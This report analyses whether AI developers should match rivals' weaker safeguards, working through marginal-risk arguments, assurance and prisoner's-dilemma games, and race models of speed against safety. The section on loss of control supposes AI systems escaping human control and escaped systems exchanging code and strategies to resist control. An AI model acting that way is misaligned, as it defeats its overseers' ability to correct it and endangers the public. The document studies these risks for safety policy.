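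If a developer is 80% sure that a rival's model is as capable as its own and, independently, 80% sure that the rival's safeguards are weaker, it should be only 64% sure that both are true. Competitive pressure also encourages developers to overestimate a rival's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards. These mistakes are more dangerous than the opposite ones because they lead a developer to loosen its own safeguards when it should not.

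Models with published weights are easier to assess, because anyone can download and test them, and their developers can no longer enforce limits on their use. They are also becoming more relevant. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the gap in capability between them and closed frontier models has narrowed considerably. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available. The developer of the world's most capable model also cannot cite an equally capable rival.

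### Misuse

Suppose a developer has correctly established that an equally capable rival has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for total misuse risk to stay the same if the developer lowers its safeguards to the rival's level.

Matching a rival's weaker safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only if people who want to do harm know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Many may not know about it, because information about a model's dangerous abilities is often not public, and they may just use the best-known product. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but running a model from published weights takes hardware and some skill, while a chatbot needs only a browser. Suppose 100 people would misuse a model if they could, and 60 of them know about the rival's model and are able to use it. The developer's strict safeguards stop the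 other 40. If the developer drops those safeguards, the number of people who get help rises from 60 to 100.

Finally, the two models must be no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths. Suppose a harmful project has two stages, and one model succeeds at the first stage 80% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, while the other model has the opposite strengths. Either model alone completes the project 16% of the time, but someone who can use both will choose the better one for each stage and succeed 64% of the time. A developer that matched its rival would therefore quadruple the chance of success, even though its model was no more capable overall than its rival's.

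These conditions are judgements, and Williams and colleagues do not measure how often the conditions fail. The conditions probably fail least often for skilled and determined attackers, who will look for the best tool, and more often for people with little expertise, whom many misuse filters are meant to stop.

For misuse, then, the argument works in a fairly narrow set of cases. The rival's model should be well known, easy to use, and at least as good at the particular task, and the two models should not have complementary strengths. It also matters whether the rival can undo its mistake. A company that sells access to a closed model can add a filter later, leaving the developer that matched it with weaker safeguards. Published weights stay public, so they support a more lasting relaxation of safeguards. Even then, the developer could justify relaxing only the safeguards that block what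 the public model already does.

### Accidents

The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model, and those people are no safer because another careless model is available. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice, help with suicide attempts, and what some call "AI psychosis" as examples. Suppose a developer with 200 million users weakens a protection, and serious cases rise from one to three per million users each year. That is 400 more cases a year, whatever its rivals are doing. The total would rise by less if some of those users had come from equally careless competitors, where they would have faced the same danger.

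The argument therefore fails for most accidents. This counts less against the competitor clauses, because safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes and leave everyday harms to other policies. It would matter if companies began to use the same reasoning in those policies.

### Loss of control

Williams and colleagues think total risk is even less likely to stay the same when the danger is an AI system escaping human control. That can happen without a malicious user choosing between models, so each unsafe system is another chance for it to happen.

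If *n* systems each have an independent probability *p* of causing a loss-of-control event, the probability of at least one event is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, that probability is about 2% with two systems and about 5.9% with six. The sixth system adds 0.95 percentage points, almost as much as the first.

Suppose the rival's system has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and strong safeguards would reduce the developer's own chance from 1% to 0.1%. By the same formula, the total risk is about 1.1% with the safeguards and about 2% without them, so the developer nearly doubles the total by matching its rival. With five such rivals, dropping the safeguards would raise the total from about 5.0% to 5.9%. This absolute increase is nearly the same as with one rival, but the proportional increase is much smaller, which may make the safeguards look futile.

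One more system adds less risk when disaster is already likely. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argued that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with an example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being too poorly aligned to prevent disaster. Two developers then give an 86.4% chance of doom and three give 89.3%, so the third adds only about three points. The post's author accepted that the original calculation was too simple, but noted that it is more accurate when the risks are small. The case for matching a rival is therefore stronger when the risk is so high that nobody should want to build the system at all.

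Independence is also a strong assumption, because companies use similar technology and may share the same mistakes. If all six systems would fail in the same circumstances, the chance of at least one failure stays at 1%, and a developer that matched its rivals would not raise it. The real figure for six systems with a 1% chance each is probably somewhere between 1% and 5.9%. But six simultaneous failures could be much worse than one, and interactions between systems could make matters worse than these figures suggest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's point of view, treats interactions between AI agents as a separate source of risk from failures with a shared cause. Williams and colleagues give the example of escaped systems that exchange code and strategies and become harder to control.

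This matters for OpenAI's clause, which applies to every category of danger its framework tracks. Wallace and colleagues list these as biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the last of which is closely related to loss of control. The clause requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase overall risk. If OpenAI applies this condition honestly, it should rarely be able to use the clause for self-improvement.

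### Security against theft

Comparing with rivals is more reasonable for security measures when an equally capable model is free to download, as in Google DeepMind's current provision. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow this comparison with open models for security measures. It is less clear whether the code allows it for other safeguards.

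The case is weaker when the rival's model is closed but poorly guarded. A thief might steal that model instead of the developer's, but the developer can't be sure that its rival's security is worse, and a thief who steals both could combine them.

A careless rival can also give a developer reason to tighten its security, because the rival may try to steal its model weights. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced AI protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats.

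### Whether strictness costs too much influence

A defender of competitor clauses can accept all of this and still argue that a careful developer should sometimes lower its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first, and Anthropic fears that a careful developer would lose its influence this way. GovAI's researchers criticise the comparison with rivals but agree that this collective action problem is real.

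In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible for the "business pain" they cause. He warns that burdensome requirements with modest benefits lead staff to follow the rules' wording but not their purpose, and turn people against safety work generally.

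According to this reply, matching may increase the immediate risk, but the developer's continued influence is worth it. In the example with five careless rivals, a developer that drops its safeguards would have to persuade each rival to reduce its risk from 1% to about 0.82% just to bring the total back to where it was. It is uncertain whether a developer can do this, but it is conceivable, especially if the developer invents a cheap safeguard that others adopt.

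The reply also depends on how much the safeguard would weaken a company's competitive position. Karnofsky's main examples are a long pause and security against state-backed hackers, which he thinks Anthropic could not achieve quickly without something close to a pause. These measures could plausibly make a company lose its place at the frontier. A filter on dangerous biology questions is much less likely to do so, and Anthropic has kept its own. So the need for influence is a fair reason not to promise a unilateral pause, but it does little to justify removing ordinary misuse filters.

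### Comparisons with other industries

Other industries also measure risk against a baseline, but Williams and colleagues say companies in those industries rarely use a competitor's failings to justify their own. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. The closest parallel they found is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may seem to add fairly little risk if several already do, whereas work with a new pathogen would create a new danger. But those laboratories are strictly regulated. *marginal risk is bs* argues the opposite, that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable when a second, equally careless one opens.

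European transport regulation has a rule that looks more like a competitor clause. The rule, known by its French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new railway system therefore has to be at least as safe as good existing systems, and an operator could not use one unusually dangerous line as its benchmark. GAMAB can thus prevent the decline in standards that a competitor clause can allow.

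Even this rule does not guarantee that total risk stays the same. A new train that replaces an equally safe old one leaves passengers in the same danger as before, but one that runs on an additional line will lead to more accidents overall, which society may accept because more people can travel. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases of replacement, in which an organisation compares an AI system with the process it would take over from. Frontier models mostly operate alongside their rivals instead of replacing them, so a developer's model can be as safe as a competitor's and still add to total risk.

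The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that developers commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline". If that baseline means the best current practice, the commitment would resemble the transport rule. If it means the least protected model on the market, developers could follow their weakest rival.

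## The assurance game: being strict only if others are

A developer that rejects the argument from marginal risk may still loosen its safeguards after a rival does, because being strict alone can leave it worse off than being lax like everyone else. Two models from game theory are especially relevant to this choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by being lax whatever the other does, though both would prefer that they both keep to a strict release norm. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each developer prefers to be strict if the other is and lax if the other is not. Good grounds for trusting each other would therefore be enough to keep developers strict in an assurance game, whereas even complete trust would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

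### The two games and where they come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines both games by four payoffs. *R* is the reward each player gets if both cooperate, and *P* is the punishment each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, *T*, and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff, *S*.

- Prisoner's dilemma: *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*
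- Assurance game: *R* is greater than both *T* and *P*, and both of these are greater than *S*

In both games, players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and cooperating alone is the worst result. The games differ in whether a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator or defect against one.

The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain it to psychologists.

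An early version of the assurance game appears in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, which describes hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them would leave to chase a passing hare. David Hume gave the example of two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow, and thought that a thousand people could never manage the same thing. The economist Amartya Sen gave the game its name. His *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) distinguished an "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, from an "assurance problem". *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) explains that in the assurance problem, cooperating is a player's best choice only if all the others cooperate.

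The philosopher Brian Skyrms did most to revive interest in the game, with a lecture, *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), and then a book, *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2003). *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) shows how small changes in circumstances can change the game. Two men side by side in a boat with one oar each are in a stag hunt, because one man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. If each has his own pair of oars and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each will row no matter what the other does, which Skyrms calls "Prisoner's Delight". Without the dinner, each may prefer to rest no matter what the other does, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

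### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to be strict or lax about their next release, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much one of them values each outcome, taking into account profit, reputation and its own concern about harm. The other developer has the same preferences.

| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is strict** | 4 | 0 |
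| **Developer is lax** | 3 | 2 |

The developer prefers to be strict if its rival is strict (4 against 3) and lax if its rival is lax (2 against 0), so this is an assurance game. Its choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability it gives to the rival being strict:

- Being strict is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average.
- Being lax is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average.

Being strict is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3. This threshold is the required confidence, the probability of others cooperating above which a player does best to cooperate too. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will be strict should still be lax, even though it wants both of them to be strict.

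More generally, the required confidence is (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)]. Here *P* − *S*, the developer's loss from being strict when its rival is lax, is 2, and *R* − *T*, its gain from being strict when its rival is also strict, is 1.

If the payoff for being lax against a strict rival rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to launch can win a much larger market, the developer prefers to be lax whatever its rival does. Being lax is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every probability, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. As the payoff approaches 4, the developer needs much more confidence that its rival will be strict before it prefers to be strict itself. It needs 80% confidence when the payoff is 3.5 and about 95% when it is 3.9.

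Frontier developers have more than one rival. Suppose a developer has five, and the payoffs are as in the table, except that being strict is the better choice only if all five rivals are strict, as in Sen's version. The developer must then be two-thirds sure that all five will be strict before it has reason to be strict itself. If it thinks the rivals are equally likely to be strict and choose independently, it must consider each one about 92% likely to be strict, because 0.92^5 is about 2/3. At 80% each, the chance that all five will be strict is only 33%.

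If being strict were still worthwhile with one lax rival out of five, the developer would need to be only about 77% confident that each rival would be strict. It would also need less confidence if the rivals tended to act alike, for example because they answered to the same regulators. But Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model, so it more closely resembles the case where all the rivals must be strict.

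### Why the worse outcome can last

The two-developer assurance game has two stable outcomes, one in which both developers are strict and one in which both are lax. If both are strict, a developer that turns lax reduces its payoff from 4 to 3. If both are lax, a developer that turns strict reduces its payoff from 2 to 0. These outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An industry could therefore remain lax even though every company in it would prefer everyone to be strict.

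Being lax is also the safer choice, because it brings at least 2, whereas being strict may bring nothing. A developer that thought its rival equally likely to be strict or lax would expect 2 from being strict and 2.5 from being lax. Theorists therefore call the lax outcome "risk-dominant", a term that applies whenever a developer would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival will be strict before choosing to be strict itself.

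Theorists disagree about whether this safety should outweigh the shared benefit of cooperating. Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, argues that in an assurance game neither player would expect the outcome they both like less, so they would reach the better one. Skyrms holds that rational players can reach it but need "a measure of trust" to do so. John Harsanyi helped develop a theory that gave priority to the better outcome, but later decided to rely on risk dominance alone.

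Experiments support Skyrms more than Taylor on this point. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had students in Manchester play two assurance games, and those who could not communicate mostly settled on the safe choice. In a similar experiment in Barcelona, reported in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness 1998), players who could not communicate cooperated only 35% of the time.

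It may also be easier to fall into the worse outcome than to leave it. If a developer must be 67% sure that its rival will be strict before being strict itself, one that starts out 90% sure turns lax after losing 23 points of confidence, while one that starts out 10% sure must gain 57 points to turn strict. Skyrms notes that the usual theory of rational choice does not explain how or why players would change their minds like this.

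### How repetition changes the game

Developers release models repeatedly, so a company that takes advantage of a rival today may suffer for it later. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the earlier version, where being lax against a strict rival has a payoff of 5, suppose there is a 50% chance after each release that the two developers will face the same choice again. They would then play two rounds on average.

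Suppose also that each developer considers only two strategies. It can always be lax, or it can start out strict and turn lax permanently if its rival is ever lax. The second strategy is an unforgiving form of conditional deference. The developer's expected totals are:

| | Rival is strict until let down | Rival is always lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is strict until let down** | 8 | 2 |
| **Developer is always lax** | 7 | 4 |

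A developer that takes advantage of its rival gets 5 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. If both stay strict, each expects a total of 8. Being strict is now the best reply to a conditionally strict rival, so this is an assurance game, and the required confidence is again 2/3. If the chance of another round is 80%, the required confidence falls to about 22%. If that chance is below one third, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

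Skyrms works through a similar case and concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into a stag hunt without solving it, since the players must still trust each other. Taylor proves a related result for a more forgiving strategy, in which a player copies the other's last move. He also shows that cooperation breaks down if both players know which round will be the last. They will defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first round.

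For AI developers, this argument depends on how much they expect later rounds to matter. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the paper behind the OpenAI post on cooperation, warns that very rapid progress could make the situation more like a game played once. A company that expects its next model to automate its research, and so give it a lasting lead, has less reason to fear retaliation. Rivals also have to notice that a company has been lax before they can retaliate. When they do so with a lax release of their own, the public bears part of the harm.

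### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Askell and her coauthors, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, use the same comparison of expected payoffs to identify five factors that encourage companies to develop AI responsibly. The table applies each factor to the original example, where the required confidence was 67%, by changing one number at a time.

| Factor | What it means | Change in the example | Required confidence |
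|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer is more confident that its rival will be strict | *p* rises | 67% |
| Shared upside | Both gain more when both are strict | 4 becomes 5 | 50% |
| Low exposure | A developer loses less by being strict alone | 0 becomes 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | A developer gains less by being lax alone | 3 becomes 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Both do worse when both are lax | 2 becomes 1 | 50% |

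Trust makes a developer more confident that its rival will be strict, while the other factors reduce how confident it needs to be before being strict itself. These effects can reinforce each other. If a developer knows that its rival now loses less by being strict alone, it has more reason to expect the rival to be strict.

OpenAI gives examples from other industries. Electronics manufacturers had to stop using lead solder to sell their products in the European Union, so a competitor that went on using it did them little harm (low exposure). A company that makes USB connectors gains little by departing from the standard, because its connectors would not fit most devices (low advantage). Liability and regulation can have similar effects on AI companies by making lax practice more expensive.

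If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will choose to be strict only if something makes being strict together more attractive than being lax alone. When being lax against a strict rival has a payoff of 5, raising the 0 to 1 or lowering the 2 to 1 doesn't change the developer's choice, and neither does more trust. Reassuring developers about each other is therefore a reasonable policy in an assurance game but a poor one in a prisoner's dilemma.

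### Aumann's objection to promises

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that players in an assurance game may learn nothing from each other's promises. Developers therefore may not be able to solve the problem by promising to be strict, even though each would have a reason to keep its promise if it expected the others to keep theirs.

In Aumann's example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A hunter who plans to hunt rabbits still wants the other to hunt stag, because 8 is better than 7, so both hunters would promise to hunt stag whatever they planned to do. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness). The same objection applies to the two developers. A lax developer gets 3 if its rival is strict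 and 2 if its rival is lax, so it would also want its rival to believe a false promise to be strict.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept this logic but suspect that talking would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. A hunter who expects the other to believe the promise does best by keeping it. Farrell had argued earlier that Aumann's objection is compelling if people decide what to do before deciding what to say, but less clearly so if they speak first. Schlag and Vida (2015) later developed a theory of when players should believe talk about future plans and talk about past actions.

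Charness tested Farrell's idea by letting one player in each pair send a written message. When senders wrote the message before choosing a move, those who promised to cooperate did so 94% of the time, and the pairs reached the better outcome in 86% of cases, compared with 19% without messages. When senders had to choose first, the results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, players promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were defections.

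Clark and colleagues got results closer to Aumann's prediction. Both players sent messages at the same time, before choosing. When both had promised to cooperate, they followed through less than half the time, compared with more than 96% of the time in a similar game where a player who intended to play safe had no reason to care what the other did.

The difference between the two experiments is hard to explain. The game Clark and colleagues used required a confidence of 7/8, the same as one of Charness's games, where messages worked well. It may matter that only one player spoke in Charness's experiment, but Charness cites an earlier study in which messages from both players worked better than messages from one, though Aumann's objection did not apply to the game in that study. Promises can evidently help in an assurance game, but they are not dependable.

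These results suggest that developers give more weight to a promise a company makes before it decides how to handle a release than to one made afterward. A company that has already cut its testing short has an incentive to say that it tests thoroughly. A penalty for breaking promises would also help. In the example, a lax developer gains one point if its rival believes a false promise, so a penalty of more than one point would remove the incentive to make false promises.

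### Which game developers are in

Being strict alone is the worst result for a company in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. The games differ in whether the company would rather be the only lax developer in a strict industry, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or be strict along with the rest. Journalists often describe AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* did so in July 2026, on the grounds that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition that made a similar point about acting alone. These points apply equally to an assurance game, so they don't show which game the companies are in.

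There are reasons to think AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma and reasons to think they face a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues note that companies gain more by cutting corners when they are close together at the front of a race, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. But they assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and acknowledge that this may be wrong because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and the market's response. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that people often mistake stag hunts for prisoner's dilemmas, and suggests checking whether the situation repeats and whether reputation could weed out bad actors. Both conditions seem to hold for AI companies, at least to some extent.

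Companies' concern about harm also matters. Farrell and Rabin report that when people play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes, they often behave as though they want to cooperate if the other player does. The defections in Charness's experiment show that this doesn't always happen, and the stakes for AI companies are much higher. Askell and colleagues think people at these companies care about their products' effects, and warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can lead them to behave that way.

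Which game developers are playing probably depends on the safeguard. A cheap filter that customers hardly notice may be worth having whatever rivals do, as in Prisoner's Delight, and Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. An extra month of testing looks more like an assurance game, since a company might accept the delay if its rivals did too, and might gain little from being a month ahead. A year-long pause looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because if the leading companies are only a few months apart, a company that kept going alone could gain an enormous lead.

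Much of the obvious evidence fits both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. A company in either game might be lax when its rivals are lax. It might also ask for binding rules, because players in both games prefer everyone being strict to everyone being lax. Executives have said they would slow down if others did, which fits an assurance game. But Aumann's objection applies here, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same thing.

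Better evidence would come from how a company behaves when it believes its rivals are strict, which would also help tell deference from profit-seeking. Another test would be to give companies reliable information about each other's safeguards without penalizing weak ones. That could be enough to keep them strict in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Internal estimates of what a few months' lead is worth would help too, though companies have little reason to publish them.

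### What the two-player model leaves out

The two developers in the example have identical payoffs, but real companies' payoffs differ. Suppose the leading company gets 3 from being lax against a strict rival, while a challenger gets 5 because it badly needs to catch up. The challenger will be lax whatever the leader does. If the leader knows this, it will be lax too, even though it would have preferred to be strict with a strict rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general case, in which both players defect if one has a dominant reason to do so and the other knows it. Evidence that most developers are conditional cooperators is therefore only limited reassurance, because a single exception can make others lax.

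Newcomers can have a similar effect. If a developer thinks each of its five rivals is 95% likely to be strict, the chance that all five will be is 77%, which is above the required 67%. If a sixth rival enters with even odds of being strict, the chance that all six will be falls to 39%, even if the developer trusts the original five as much as before. The effect is smaller if the developer can tolerate one lax rival, or if the newcomer's models are too weak to take its customers.

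Strictness also comes in degrees. Askell and colleagues admit that treating companies as either cooperating or defecting is a simplification, because companies can invest different amounts in safety. Race models, which add speed and accumulated risk, allow for this more easily. Taylor shows that when people choose how much to contribute to a shared good, the result can be a mixture of games. A person may contribute nothing if others contribute nothing, start once others have done enough to make it worthwhile, and then cut back as others contribute more. Developers could approach research into safeguards that everyone can use in the same way. A company might join an effort that its rivals had started but let them do most of the work, so more effort by some developers would not always lead to more from the rest.

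Finally, the players in the example see each other's past moves perfectly, whereas developers often cannot tell whether a rival is being strict. A company may also be lax by accident, because it did not foresee the results of spending too little on safety. Such mistakes are especially damaging if developers never forgive. Suppose two developers are always strict, but at each release each has a 5% chance of looking lax to the other. The chance that neither has misjudged the other after ten releases is only about 36%. Askell and colleagues suggest that some forgiveness can keep one misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust, though a developer that forgives too readily gives its rivals less reason to stay strict.

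## Race models and the experiments that test them

Race models differ from the assurance game in that developers compete to reach a prize first, and safety work slows them down. Theorists then work out how careful each developer would be, given how careful the others are. This helps show when a developer that cares about safety would still cut corners because of its rivals. Until recently, nobody had tested these models against how real people behave.

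### A race that one team wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins outright. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

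A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by a small amount ε, two things happen:

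- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- The victories it would have had anyway become more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*.

Teams choose complete safety if μ is at least *en*. Otherwise, they cut safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous, while its gain from pulling ahead stays the same.

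The model has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model because the leader learns how close the second team is. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could win by choosing a level just under 0.2, and it would, since it prefers a 20% chance of success to a rival's victory. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.3, because the second team would then have to give up all its precautions to catch up. If its lead were smaller, the leader would have to lower its safety level further.

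Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, mainly the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%. When capability matters little and enmity is low, two teams that know everything can also be safer than two that know only their own capability (a 67% risk against 78% with both μ and *e* at 0.5). Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the table's most dangerous two-team case, halving enmity reduces it from 42% to 23%.

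### Whether it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

The 2013 model's finding about information weakens the case for developers being more open with each other. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that the finding depends on the extreme assumption that the team with even the slightest lead is certain to win. In their model of two competitors, luck also affects who wins, and a "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. The 2013 model is the special case in which decisiveness is infinite.

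Learning a rival's capability can lead competitors to compete less if they are far apart, or to cut corners if they are close. In a highly decisive race, the second effect is stronger, and openness is dangerous. In a less decisive race, cutting corners improves the odds of winning only slightly, so most competitors that know their relative position choose to be safer, while those that don't know it remain willing to take risks. Openness is therefore often safer in such a race.

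Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because losers tend to be weaker competitors that cut more corners. Each competitor can also rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own.

Both of these models have a single round of choices, so developers can't react to what their rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. The longer progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to speed up.

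For frontier developers, this suggests that openness about capabilities is fairly safe as long as a small lead brings only somewhat more sales. It could become dangerous if a small lead decided the whole contest, unless the companies could also respond to each other in time. All three models deal with knowledge of a rival's capabilities, not its safeguards. A developer deciding whether to defer to its rivals needs to know about both, and nothing in the models suggests that openness about safeguards would do harm.

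### Choosing to be safe or unsafe in every round

A developer that chooses its safety level only once also cannot start out careful and become careless when a rival does. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a player is either safe or unsafe. Safe players pay a cost, while unsafe players move *s* times as fast but risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. The probability of disaster is *p* for a player that is always unsafe. Unsafe players may also be found out and earn nothing that round. Players share a market worth 4 in every round, and whoever finishes first gets a much larger prize.

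The main calculations compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe player plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move, which is a simple form of conditional deference. In a simulated population of 100, players repeatedly imitate whichever strategies are earning the most.

The results depend on the length of the race. A prize of 10,000 over only 100 rounds is worth 100 a round, and the market hardly matters. Two safe players each get half the prize on average. Two unsafe players finish *s* times as fast, so they earn *s* times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. The players are therefore better off both being safe if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is a disaster risk above 33% for *s* = 1.5.

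Safe play spreads only if it does better than unsafe play against an even mix of the two. A safe player gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets *s*(1 − *p*) times the prize against a safe rival, and half as much against an unsafe one. Safe play therefore does better only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% for *s* = 1.5. At any risk between 33% and 78%, the players would all prefer a safe race but end up in an unsafe one. With more than two players, this range grows because a single unsafe player is enough to take the prize.

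Reciprocating does not change these limits. A conditionally safe player that meets an unsafe one falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so it misses the prize just as an always-safe player would. Retaliating can only reduce the unsafe player's market income, which is tiny compared with the prize.

In a race of a million rounds the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and market income decides almost everything. If nobody is ever found out, a player earns the following per round, before any disaster:

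| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

An always-safe player does better than an unsafe one against an even mix of the two if 1 + 0.6 > (1 − *p*)(2.4 + 2), which requires a disaster risk above 64%. A conditionally safe player loses almost nothing against an unsafe rival, because from the second round onward it earns 2 and limits the rival to 2 as well. The same comparison favors it if 1 + 2 > (1 − *p*)(2 + 2), so the risk need only exceed 25%. Above that level, the threat of retaliation is enough to keep players safe without outside enforcement.

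This probably overstates the effect. The published formula leaves out the disaster risk that a conditionally safe player faces once it starts copying an unsafe rival. Including that risk raises the figure from 25% to 50%, which is still well below 64%. Retaliation also becomes less useful if unsafe players are often detected. At a 50% chance of detection, a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 1.8 per round and the unsafe one earns 1.2, so the safe player does better by staying safe than by retaliating.

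Han and colleagues conclude that when the disaster risk is low, policy should sometimes encourage unsafe play because it speeds up innovation. But they measure welfare by the players' average earnings, and even when they let a disaster spread, it reaches only other participants in the race. Their conclusion therefore does not carry over to harms that fall on the public.

The contrast fits Askell and colleagues' warning that very rapid progress could make competition more like a game played once. A company is in something like the long race if it expects to make money from a series of models, and in something like the short one if it believes the next model or two will decide everything.

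### The number of rivals and their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, dividing the same industry total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which makes progress faster and catastrophe more likely.

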